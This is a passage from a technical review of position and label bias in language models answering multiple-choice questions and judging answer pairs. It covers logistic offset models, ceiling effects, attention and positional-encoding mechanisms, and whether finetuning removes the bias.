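- probability of choosing the first option = σ(*b* + *d*) when the better answer stands first;
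- probability of choosing the first option = σ(*b* − *d*) when the better answer stands last.

In the second case the model is right when it does not choose the first option, so its accuracy is 1 − σ(*b* − *d*) = σ(*d* − *b*). The table gives the results for a constant offset of *b* = 0.5.

| Content signal *d* | Accuracy, better answer first | Accuracy, better answer last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
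| 0 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 points |
| 1 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 19.5 points |
| 3 | 97.1% | 92.4% | 4.7 points |
| 5 | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.7 points |

The offset is the same in every row, but the gap is 35 times larger in the top row than in the bottom row. This is because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so the same offset changes a probability of 50% much more than a probability of 99%.

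Now suppose that fallback is right, and that *b* is 0.5 when *d* is 0 or 1 but zero when *d* is 3 or 5. The gaps would be 24.5, 19.5, 0 and 0 points. The two accounts would predict the same gaps on the hard questions, and gaps less than 5 points apart on the easy ones. A bias that grows with difficulty therefore doesn't support fallback over masking.

Greedy decoding turns the smooth curve into a threshold. With a positive offset, the model always picks the first option when *d* is between zero and *b*. Across a test, the accuracy gap equals the share of questions on which the content signal, in either direction, is weaker than the offset. If that share is 2% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, the gap rises from 2 to 30 points even though the offset is the same.

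A model below the threshold can look as if it has ignored the content. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini, when asked whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy, answered A in all four rotations of the options. But when "heat" stood at B, C or D, it still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and whatever stood at A received all the rest. The model had ruled out the other two wrong answers, so it had a content signal, but its preference for A was slightly stronger.

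### Why a near-perfect score can't rule out bias

If the masking explanation is right, easy tests are poorly suited to detecting position bias. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, examined the limits of what such tests can detect. Tamba made 24,000 calls at temperature 0 to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, using questions from five MMLU subjects. Each question appeared in all 24 possible orders of its four options, so the total is enough for 50 questions per model and subject.

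Tamba could detect bias when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, too few answers vary for a statistical test to pick up a pattern. Every frontier model scores above it on standard MMLU, so Tamba argues that finding no bias there means "not measurable" and doesn't show whether the model is biased.

Under the constant-offset model, about 30 independent answers in each order are enough for the expected gap to match the usual 95% margin of error when *d* = 0. The number needed rises to about 175 at *d* = 3 and about 1,200 at *d* = 5.

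The lower limit is harder to explain. A constant offset should produce the widest gap where accuracy is lowest, and other studies found very strong preferences in models that scored close to chance. Tamba's explanation is that the general burden of processing the question outweighs the differences between subjects. That would make subjects hard to compare, but position could still have a large effect. Both boundaries are also based on only 20 combinations, from four models and five subjects.

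Where the bias was detectable, weaker models showed a steady decline from A to D, while models in a narrow band of capability showed a drop only at D. Tamba attributes the first pattern to processing load and the second to ambiguous content. Simply defaulting to the first option would not produce a drop only at D.

### Estimating the offset from accuracies

The logistic model also works in reverse. The log-odds of a probability *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), recover the lead that produced it. Accuracy with the better answer first therefore gives *b* + *d*, accuracy with the better answer last gives *d* − *b*, and

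*b* = ½ × (log-odds of accuracy, better answer first − log-odds of accuracy, better answer last)

Half the sum of the same two log-odds gives *d*.

Labruna and colleagues did not estimate an offset, but the formula gives one from their accuracies on the Italian questions, both with and without the passage. With the passage, Gemini 1.5 scored 93.0% and 90.9%. The log-odds are 2.59 and 2.30, and half the difference is 0.14. The table gives the same calculation for all five models, where a positive *b* means a preference for the first option.

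| Model | *b*, with passage | *b*, without passage | *d*, with passage | *d*, without passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 2.23 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 2.35 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 2.44 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2 | 0.12 | −0.17 | 2.47 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.07 | −0.30 | 2.41 | 0.86 |

Sampling error is about ±0.06 with the passage and ±0.04 without it. Gemma 3 fits the masking account because its accuracy gap tripled while its estimated offset stayed about the same. The offset rose for Gemini 1.5 and Llama, as the fallback account predicts. It changed sign for Gemini 2 and Phi-4.

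Invalid replies inflate the rise for Llama. Excluding them changes Llama's estimates to 0.55 and 0.66, and Gemini 1.5's to 0.17 and 0.39.

A larger problem is that each accuracy is an average over thousands of questions of varying difficulty, while the formula treats them as equally hard. Suppose a model's offset is 0.5 on every question. With the passage, it is firmly right on 90% of questions (*d* = 5) and firmly wrong on 10% (*d* = −5). Its accuracies are 89.7% and 89.1%, and the formula gives an offset of 0.04. Without the passage, it is firmly right on 40%, firmly wrong on 10%, and does not know the answer to the other half (*d* = 0). Its accuracies are 71.1% and 58.5%, and the formula gives 0.28. The second estimate is seven times the first, although the true offset is the same in both cases.

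Pooling always shrinks the estimate of a constant offset towards zero, and the effect is largest when the model strongly favours one answer on most questions. The rises for Gemini 1.5 and Llama could therefore still come from a constant offset.

When choosing between two irrelevant answers, Llama picked the first about 86% of the time, excluding invalid replies, so that offset would have to be at least 1.8. An offset of 1.8 would also fit Llama's other results if the content left it completely undecided on about 13% of the questions with the passage and 44% without it, and determined its choice on the rest. Those shares are plausible, so even Llama's behaviour, the best match for the fallback account in that study, doesn't rule out masking.

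Mixing easy and hard questions can't reverse the sign of the bias, because if *b* is positive on every question, accuracy is higher on every question when the better answer comes first. The bias of Gemini 2 and Phi-4 changed sign between the two conditions, so neither model can have a constant offset. Gemma 3 can't either, because its offset was steady when the passage was removed but fell to −0.36 when both answers were irrelevant.

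These reversals don't establish fallback either. The instructions also changed between the two conditions, which may have moved the offset. Or the offset may differ between questions but stay fixed for each one. Phi-4 might, for instance, favour the first option on questions about dates and the last on questions about people. Removing the passages would then change which questions were close enough for position to matter, and the average could reverse even though the offset for each question stayed the same.

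### Reading the offset from a model's scores

Pooling is avoidable when researchers can see a model's scores for each option. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used such scores to study attitudes to financial risk. They borrowed a discrete-choice model, a method economists use to infer how much people value each feature of a product from the choices they make. Each prompt offered two investment portfolios, labelled A and B, with an expected return and a standard deviation for each. For seven open models, the researchers fitted

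lead of A over B = α + θ₁ × (difference in expected return) + θ₂ × (difference in risk)

The term α is the position offset *b*, and the other two terms make up *d*. Here *d* is the strength of the model's own preference, since a choice between more return and less risk has no correct answer. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, which separates the two parts without any assumption about how the model values risk:

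- *b* = ½ × (lead of the first option in the original order + its lead in the swapped order)
- *d* = ½ × (lead of the first option in the original order − its lead in the swapped order)

Because the first option was always A, α could include a label bias, but Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they used random tokens as labels.

They then sorted 3,780 swap tests into three equal groups. In the first, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. In the second, the model had to trade return against risk. In the third, the two portfolios were equally good on the model's own estimated scale of value.

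| Type of pair | Average strength of the content signal | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both counts | 6.1 | 0% |
| Return against risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Equal value to the model | 1.8 | 42% |

Buchanan and Foster conclude that position bias is always present in the scores but affects choices only when the options are close, which is the masking account. The flip rates alone don't establish this, because the fallback account predicts the same pattern. The accounts differ on whether *b* changes, and other results in the paper are relevant to this difference.

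The researchers drew random pairs of portfolios, sorted them into thirds by how hard the choice should be for the model, and compared the average offset in each third. They also had the models choose between two identical portfolios, where *d* is zero and only position can matter. For these pairs they report an index of even-handedness, 2/(1 + e<sup>|lead|</sup>), which equals 1 when both labels get the same probability. Solving it for the lead gives a minimum for the average size of the offset, regardless of direction.

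| Model | Average offset, random pairs | Largest difference between thirds | Minimum size of offset, identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.36 | 0.43 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.99 | 0.37 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.60 | 0.61 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.72 | 0.85 | over 10 |

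Among the random pairs, Llama 3.1 70B gives the strongest support for masking, because its offset barely changed with the difficulty of the choice. But its offset was more than three times as large with identical portfolios, enough to give one position about 87% of the probability instead of 64%. In six of the seven models, the offset on identical portfolios was far larger than the average on different ones. If the direction varied from one portfolio to the next, the offset still wouldn't be constant.

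This is the strongest evidence here that position preferences can grow when the content gives a model no basis for choosing, as the fallback account predicts. However, identical options are unusual in a prompt, and a model may react to that oddity. Gemma 2 also showed the opposite pattern, with a smaller offset on identical portfolios than its average on different ones.

The differences between thirds give the distance between the highest and lowest offsets but don't identify which thirds had them, so a large difference doesn't mean that the offset was greatest on hard choices. The offset also depends on how the pairs are selected. Qwen3-8B had an offset of −0.99 on random pairs, but +0.30 on a set chosen to estimate risk attitudes precisely.

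### How often answers change and where they go

Ok and colleagues separate two things that a single bias score mixes together. They ran 41 open models on up to 12 benchmarks, rotating the options so that each one appeared once in every position. A question whose answer never changes then contributes equally to all positions, so only the questions with changing answers can make the overall split uneven. It follows that

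unevenness of all choices = share of questions whose answer changes × unevenness of the choices on those questions

The researchers measure unevenness by the standard deviation of the positions' shares. The share of questions whose answer changed was strongly correlated with accuracy (rank correlation −0.95), while the unevenness of those answers was only weakly correlated with it. So as models did worse, many more of their answers depended on order, but those answers did not become nearly as concentrated on favoured positions.

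Each model's general preference among the letters, which the researchers estimated from a separate 5% of the questions, did predict the unevenness. On four-option tests, the answers that changed leaned in nearly the same direction as that preference, with a median similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers scrambled the letters, the similarity fell to −0.10. This fits masking well, since a model's answers to close questions follow its general preference. A stricter test would estimate the preference only from questions whose answer never changed, because the separate 5% also included questions whose answer did.

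Ok and colleagues also checked whether answers change because the model is wrong or because two options are close. In about 85% of comparisons, a question whose answer changed had a smaller gap between its two most probable options than a question whose answer stayed the same. This was still true in 70% of comparisons with questions that the model got wrong in every order, so closeness is linked to changed answers even apart from accuracy. They make no claim about what causes the changes.

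When Khan and colleagues damaged Qwen3-0.6B with random noise, its position preference changed in a way that difficulty can't explain. Averaging a model's probabilities over four rotations of the answer options cancels any constant preference for a position, so accuracy after averaging roughly measures how much content the model can still use. This accuracy was almost the same after two different draws of noise, 45.4% and 44.5%, but the model's choices were more than twice as unbalanced after one draw as after the other.

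Neither account fully explains the results. Offsets change more than simple masking allows, as the reversals in Gemini 2 and Phi-4 show. But they also change for reasons other than difficulty, including the damage to Qwen3-0.6B, the overall quality of the options and where the article appears in the prompt. Masking probably explains much of the increase in changed answers, because any offset has more effect on close decisions, but it doesn't explain why the offset itself varies.

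### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The missing experiment would weaken the content signal in small steps. A researcher could take reading-comprehension questions and replace the sentences that support the answer, one at a time, with irrelevant sentences of equal length. Unlike in the Italian test, the instructions, options and prompt length would stay the same.

At every step, the researcher would show the model both orders, read the probabilities of the two labels, and calculate *b* and *d* for each question separately. Plotting *b* against *d* would then show which account is right. Under masking, the line would be flat, with the same offset *b* whether a question's answer is obvious or the evidence is gone. Under fallback, the offset would be close to zero when *d* is large and grow as *d* approaches zero. If the offset rose for some kinds of question and fell for others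 as *d* changed, that would point to a third explanation, in which the offset depends on what the options say.

The reply format would also have to stay fixed, since Phi-3.5-Vision favoured A almost only when it replied with a bare letter. Shuffling the labels would show whether any change in *b* comes from the option's position or its letter. Where a model's probabilities aren't available, the researcher could estimate them by asking each question many times at temperature 1, although easy questions would need very many runs.

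The choice of questions matters as much as the prompt. Studying only questions whose answers flipped when the order changed selects for large offsets. The sample also has to include questions on which the order made no visible difference, because the two accounts differ on those.

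## What inside a model produces a preference for a position?

A model can treat two positions differently because it has mechanisms for handling word order, but those mechanisms don't determine which position it favours. That seems to depend largely on what the model has learned, including how it turns a chosen answer into a letter.

### The causal mask

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. It updates these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, using weights that add up to 1. A second step, the MLP, then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score every possible next token, including the answer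 letters A, B, C and D.

The causal mask lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a model can be trained to predict every next token in a text without seeing the answer. When a model judges two summaries, the tokens of the second can therefore use information from the first, but not the reverse.

Information from early tokens also has more routes to the end of the prompt, both directly and through every token in between. The table shows how much each of four tokens contributes to the fourth token's list if every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it.

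| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 1 layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Attention only, 2 layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Attention only, 3 layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Half of each list carried over, 3 layers | 38% | 22% | 16% | 24% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the first three rows. In a model with only attention, a causal mask and weights of limited size, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. For the token at place *j*, after *t* layers,

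share of token *j* ≤ *C* × (1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)<sup>*t*</sup>

where *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. The limit shrinks faster for later tokens, whatever the text says. Attention weights can become very small but never exactly zero, so the routes through early tokens always stay open.

The theorem has limited relevance to multiple-choice questions, because the first token of a prompt usually belongs to the instructions, not to option A. Option A does come before option D, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the advantage from coming earlier in a model with a fixed number of layers.

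It also leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's list forward and add the result of attention to it. The last row of the table includes a simple version of them, which restores much of the fourth token's influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) added residual connections to the theory in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* and found that the first token doesn't necessarily dominate. In the models they studied, influence was often highest at the ends of the text and lowest in the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence fell from 0.62 to 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match.

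This pattern can appear without training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found it in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, and also in the trained version. But Chowdhury measured how strongly the model's final state responds to small changes in each token, and doesn't claim that this directly measures how well a model retrieves information. A token in one option can strongly influence the final state without making the model choose that option.

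### Encodings that favour nearby tokens

Most models also use a position encoding, which builds the order of the tokens into the attention weights. The easiest kind to analyse lowers a token's attention score by *m* for every token of distance, so nearby tokens get more weight. Rotary encoding, the most popular kind, rotates the numbers used to compute attention by an angle that depends on position. It also tends to give nearby tokens more weight, but the effect is weaker.

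Within one layer, then, the encoding pulls towards the end of the prompt, while the mask pulls towards the beginning as layers accumulate. For the simple encoding, Wu and colleagues calculated where influence peaks:

distance of the peak ≈ number of layers / (e<sup>*m*</sup> − 1)

With 32 layers and *m* = 0.5, the peak is about 49 tokens back. With 64 layers and the same *m*, it is about 99 tokens back, and with 32 layers and *m* = 1, it is about 19. The token 49 places back might belong to the first of four short options or to the last of four long ones, so the same architecture could favour either end of a list.

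Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained from scratch. Each network received eight labelled items, then another item that matched one of them, and had to give the match's label. When the match was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions during training, adding layers strengthened the bias towards early items under every position encoding. Both kinds of encoding reduced that bias, the simple one more so.

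The researchers then trained networks on data in which the match was always first or last. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle, while those with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning. The dip did not appear when the match was spread evenly across positions in the training data, so a model's preference also depends on where useful information appeared in its training texts.

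### Making the options symmetrical

The mask and the position encoding are the only parts of a transformer whose calculations depend on order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, used this fact to build PINE, a method that makes an existing model treat the options alike without further training. It changes the attention step in three ways:

1. The tokens of each option can draw on all the other options, including later ones. Inside an option, each token still draws only on earlier tokens, so the sentences keep their word order.
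2. The model calculates how relevant the options are to one another without using their positions. It then assigns new positions, with the most relevant option nearest to the token doing the calculation.
3. The model does this in every layer, so the original order can't re-enter later.

Wang and colleagues prove that the output is then the same for every order of the options. The proof covers moving whole blocks of text without changing them. If swapping two answers also changes which one is labelled A, the text in the blocks changes, and a label bias could remain.

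They tested PINE on RewardBench, a collection of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of six of the nine models on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Shuffled order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
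| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with the shuffled order and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But a shuffled test should score close to the average of the two fixed orders, and for four of the nine models it scored below both, which the paper doesn't explain. If PINE is compared with that average instead, the mean gain across the nine models falls from 7.1 points to about 3.6, and Llama 3 8B gains almost nothing. On the full benchmark, the mean gain is less than a point.

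The direction of the bias matters more here. On the full benchmark, Qwen 1.5 4B favoured the second answer. It was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. Its average accuracy was barely above chance, so it could hardly do the task. The 72B and 110B versions were much more accurate and favoured the first answer.

Larger models usually have more layers, so this trend fits the theory that depth strengthens the bias towards early tokens. The two Llama models don't follow the trend, since the 8B version favoured the first answer more strongly than the 70B version on reasoning questions.

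PINE's success also doesn't show that the mask and the encoding create the preference, because hiding the order of the answers removes the preference whatever its cause. For example, a model that had learned to favour the first answer would still need the mask or the encoding to tell which answer came first.

Other evidence points to particular attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each layer's attention. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) switched off heads in 41 open judges while they ran. Removing the few heads most involved in position bias cut the bias by 33% to 54%, against about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing heads selected on one benchmark also cut the bias by 51% on others. A causal mask applies to every head, so it can't by itself explain why a few of them account for so much of the bias.

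### From the right answer to the right letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the best option and then output its label. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) reports signs of these two steps in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's choice from its internal numbers. Just after the last option, a probe could read the winning option's place in the list. The letter became readable only near the point where the model answers. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the texts in place, the early signal still matched the winning option's place, and the late signal matched its new letter.

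A position preference could therefore arise when the model picks an option, and a label preference when it looks up that option's letter. This is an inference, because Wong and colleagues did not test for either bias. But they found that both models represent the first option differently from the others, perhaps because it has no earlier option to be compared with.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, located more precisely where a model produces the answer letter. They ran the same question with the correct answer under two different letters, copied one layer's activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. In OLMo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying layer 24 was enough to switch the letter, mostly because of a single attention head. Later layers raised the chosen letter's score, and only one to four of the 32 heads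 in each layer contributed noticeably. The MLPs raised the scores of all four letters together, so they did little to favour one letter over the others.

A model can produce the right answer and still fail to match it to its letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested answered correctly when it could write the colour, but some did badly when they had to give the letter beside it. OLMo 7B's accuracy at giving the letter rose abruptly from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

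For the fallback account, this means that a model can score low either because it hasn't found the right answer or because it can't connect answers to letters. In the second case, it will do badly on easy questions as well as hard ones, because even when it has found the right answer, it can't use that answer to choose a letter.

The same step appears with unfamiliar labels. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, OLMo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched to the right set only in a late layer. These models have evidently learned to expect certain labels.

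### Components that favour "A"

The oldest OpenAI models in this literature, the GPT-2 family from 2019, show the most extreme label preference. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on questions whose correct answer was never A. GPT-2 Large still chose A 97.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the test set. The larger GPT-2 XL chose A only 17% of the time on one set and 98% on another, so size didn't determine the strength of the bias.

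The researchers traced much of this to particular parts of the MLPs, each of which raises the scores of certain words. One in GPT-2 Large mainly raised the scores of "A", "An" and other strings that begin with A. One in GPT-2 Medium did the same for "a", "an", "another" and "something". These lists suggest that part of the preference comes from "A" being a common English word, unlike B, C and D. Some attention heads also paid more attention to the letter A in the prompt than to the correct letter.

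Li and Gao then edited the MLP parts to lower the score of A and raise the scores of other letters. After the edit, GPT-2 Large answered 96.7% of its questions from ARC's challenge set correctly, although the far more capable Mistral 7B reached only 65% to 75% on that set in the study by Mina and colleagues. The formula for the edit raises "B/C/D/E", the paper's notation elsewhere for the correct letter, so the edit may have supplied the answers. The experiment shows that these parts can control which letter GPT-2 outputs, but not that the correct answers were already encoded in the model.

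### Uneven labels in the training data

A model learns to predict text, so it should learn how often each label follows the word "Answer". Suppose C is the most common answer in its training data, correct for 30% of questions, while A is correct for 20%. Without information from the question, the model predicts best by giving C one and a half times the probability of A, which makes C's logit higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Under greedy decoding, it would then output C every time, even though C was correct for only 30% of the training questions.

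*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, from Qwen and Llama models trained with rewards for correct answers. The models were then tested on ten-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly from A to J. Those trained on two-option questions chose A and B too often, those trained on ten-option questions spread their choices almost evenly, and the models before this training fell in between. However, two-option training never rewards any letter after B, which is a much larger imbalance than an ordinary collection of exams would contain.

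Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 1.5B favoured A in layer 20, but this preference had largely disappeared by layer 22. They mention the letter's frequency as a possible reason, but nobody in these studies counted the labels in a model's original training data and compared them with its preferences.

Frequency also fails to explain some preferences. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) cites the frequency of "A" in English as a reported cause of bias, but some models it tested avoided D instead of favouring A. In Ovcharov's exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option whichever set of labels was used.

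*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that models distribute correct answers unevenly across answer positions when they write multiple-choice questions. If developers train a new model on such questions without shuffling the options, it could learn the same imbalance.

### When the content provides little

All of these mechanisms could matter more on hard questions, where the content signal is small. Parts of this link have direct support.

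Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, by the end of its training, OLMo 7B matched answers to letters almost perfectly on the colour questions. On harder benchmarks, the content signal was smaller, and the scores of the four letters were close together even when the model answered correctly. A fixed preference for one letter would change more answers when the scores are this close, but the study didn't measure such a preference alongside the scores.

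When Li and Gao replaced the questions and options with random characters or random words, the GPT-2 models still favoured A, especially the two largest. GPT-2 Large had also chosen A almost every time on real questions, so this is evidence of a standing preference rather than one that appears when a question becomes hard.

A constant preference for certain letters explains only part of the position bias on close questions. When Ok and colleagues estimated each model's letter preference and divided it out of the probabilities, the models chose letters more evenly, but the flip rate hardly changed. If a constant preference had caused most of the flips, removing it should have prevented many of them. The remaining flips may come from preferences that vary between questions, or from near-ties that any small change in the prompt can reverse.

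The link to difficulty is entirely inferred for both the mask and the encodings. Wu and colleagues' theorem describes a pull that exists regardless of the text's content, which is consistent with the masking account. But in a real model, attention weights depend on the text, so the pull could be stronger on some questions than others.

It is also hard to tell from a model's answers whether it lacks the content signal or has it but doesn't use it. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this with probes on 50 judges. On the deliberately misleading pairs of LLMBar, the judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders. A probe of their internal activations reached 84.6%, and still reached 68.6% after they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The judges held useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect.

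On JudgeBench, the same judges scored 51.6% in a single order and 54.5% after averaging over both. The best probe reached 54.8%, so it recovered almost nothing beyond what averaging did. The fallback account describes this kind of case, and position did affect the verdicts, since averaging it out raised accuracy. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that probes can predict from a judge's internal numbers, before it gives a verdict, whether swapping the answers will change that verdict. The probes worked for all four judges tested, but they don't show which of those numbers cause the flip.

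## Why can finetuning fail to remove the bias in weaker models?

Finetuning can stop a model from choosing by position without teaching it which option is better, and it can also do the reverse. A judge that always prefers the longer answer has no position bias, but it is right only half the time if length is unrelated to quality. A judge that has learned the task may still slightly favor one position, but the content of the answers nearly always outweighs this preference. Weaker models may fail to learn the task and continue to choose by position after finetuning.

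### How an offset can survive training

Part of the explanation is an arithmetic derivation, not an experimental result. In ordinary finetuning, the loss on each example is −ln *p* nats, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Training changes the model in small steps that lower the average loss.

Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is better, so its content signal *d* is zero, and the better answer comes first in exactly half of the training pairs. With a position offset *b*, the model gives the first option a probability of σ(*b*) every time, so

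average loss = −½ ln σ(*b*) − ½ ln σ(−*b*) = ln 2 + ln cosh(*b*/2) ≈ 0.693 + *b*²/8

A model that gives both options 50% has a loss of 0.693. The remaining term is the cost of the offset.

| Offset *b* | Probability of the first option | Cost of the offset, in nats | First-pick rate, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 0.005 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.031 | 100% |
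| 1 | 73.1% | 0.120 | 100% |

At *b* = 0.2, removing the offset would lower the loss by only 0.005 nats, while learning the task could lower it by up to 0.693 nats, about 140 times as much. The slope of the loss with respect to the offset is about *b*/4, so training corrects the offset more weakly as it shrinks. Yet even this small offset makes the model pick the first option every time under greedy decoding.

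Finetuning can also leave an offset by chance. If *n* training pairs appear in random order, the better answer usually won't come first in exactly half of them. The offset that best fits the sample typically differs from zero by about 2/√*n*, which is 0.2 for 100 pairs and 0.014 for 20,000. Showing every pair in both orders removes this source of error.

The derivation predicts near-even probabilities with one-sided choices. It doesn't predict which side, since an offset towards the last option costs the same.

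It also gives no reason for weak models to keep larger offsets than strong ones. With a content signal *d*, a small offset *b* adds about ½*b*² σ(*d*)σ(−*d*) to the loss. This increase is largest when *d* is zero, and at *d* = 3 an offset of 0.2 adds only 0.0009 nats. Training therefore corrects the offset most strongly on questions the model can't answer. As the masking account implies, a model that learns the task can look less biased even if its offset hasn't changed.

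### Even probabilities and one-sided choices

An early test of the bias that remains after finetuning doesn't match the prediction. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) studied label bias on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They finetuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B separately for each task, on 16 examples, using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights.

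They measured how far the average probabilities were from even, and how much accuracy differed between labels relative to overall accuracy. A model that gives two labels 55% and 45% and always picks the first would score 0.05 on the first measure and 1 on the second. Finetuning reduced the differences in accuracy, but they remained relatively high, and the average probabilities became less even. So the bias persisted in a different form from the one the derivation predicts.

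These are averages over many tasks, including some that the models could do, and most of the labels were meaningful words, such as "yes" and "no". The labels in a sample of 16 examples can also be unbalanced by chance. If two labels are equally common, about 45% of random samples of 16 will be split 10 to 6 or more unevenly.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) finetuned three models of about 3 billion parameters to give each option the same probability regardless of its position, without using the correct answers. The share of answers that changed when the options were reversed fell by 52% on average across all models and test sets, but Microsoft's Phi-2 barely improved on three of the test sets.

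| Phi-2, before → after | Accuracy | Variance of an option's probability across orders | Answers that change when the list is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 55.2% → 55.9% | 0.027 → 0.021 | 63.3% → 62.3% |
| TeleQnA (telecommunications) | 25.7% → 26.4% | 0.030 → 0.026 | 81.1% → 80.4% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 34.1% → 34.7% | 0.051 → 0.042 | 93.7% → 92.9% |

Phi-2's probabilities varied 16% to 20% less after training, but its answers changed almost as often as before. On four-option questions, reversing the list would change 75% of a random guesser's answers and all the answers of a model that always picks the same position. Phi-2's answers changed on 93% of MedMCQA questions, so position decided most of its choices. The training objective differs from the one in the derivation, but it also penalises squared differences, so small differences add little to the loss.

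However, the result is uncertain because the same paper reports a very different one. When the researchers finetuned Phi-2 on ARC alone, its answers on the other test sets changed 76% less often. The paper doesn't explain why this worked so much better than training on those sets directly.

*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, by Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), may be another example. They had a teacher model, Llama 2 7B, answer four-option reading questions with the options in every order, and averaged its probabilities. They then trained much smaller student models to reproduce these averages from a single order.

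Three of the students scored between 26.7% and 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For one of them, DeBERTa-base, reordering the options shifted only about 5 percentage points of probability, compared with 67 for the teacher. By that measure, the student had lost the teacher's position bias without learning the task.

But the measure uses probabilities, so the student may still have picked the same position every time. DeBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large both scored 26.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.0 over four training runs. Models that always picked the same position would get these results if 26.9% of the correct answers were there, whereas random guessing would produce more variation. This is an inference, because Liusie and colleagues don't report which positions the students chose.

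DeBERTa-large averaged 47.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 21.0 points. Two runs at 26.9% and two at 68.9% would give these figures, and 68.9% is slightly above the teacher's averaged accuracy. If this happened, the same model learned the task in some runs and not in others, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failures.

Students of the same sizes did learn to compare two news summaries. On coherence, DeBERTa-base scored 62.6%, compared with 61.6% for its teacher when the teacher saw the summaries in only one order, and swapping the summaries shifted the student's probability by 3 points instead of 42. A small model can both lose the bias and learn the task, at least when the task is easy enough for it.

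### Training on both orders

The obvious remedy is to train on each comparison with the answers in both orders. *JudgeLM* (2023) did this with a 7-billion-parameter judge that learned from GPT-4's verdicts. The judge scored both answers, so it could also declare a tie. The table compares this remedy with other changes to the same judge. The last two columns show the share of pairs on which swapping the answers revealed a bias towards the answer shown first or last.

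| Training of the 7B judge | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Lean to first | Lean to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 comparisons | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| The same, with swapped copies | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 comparisons | 78.9% | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% |
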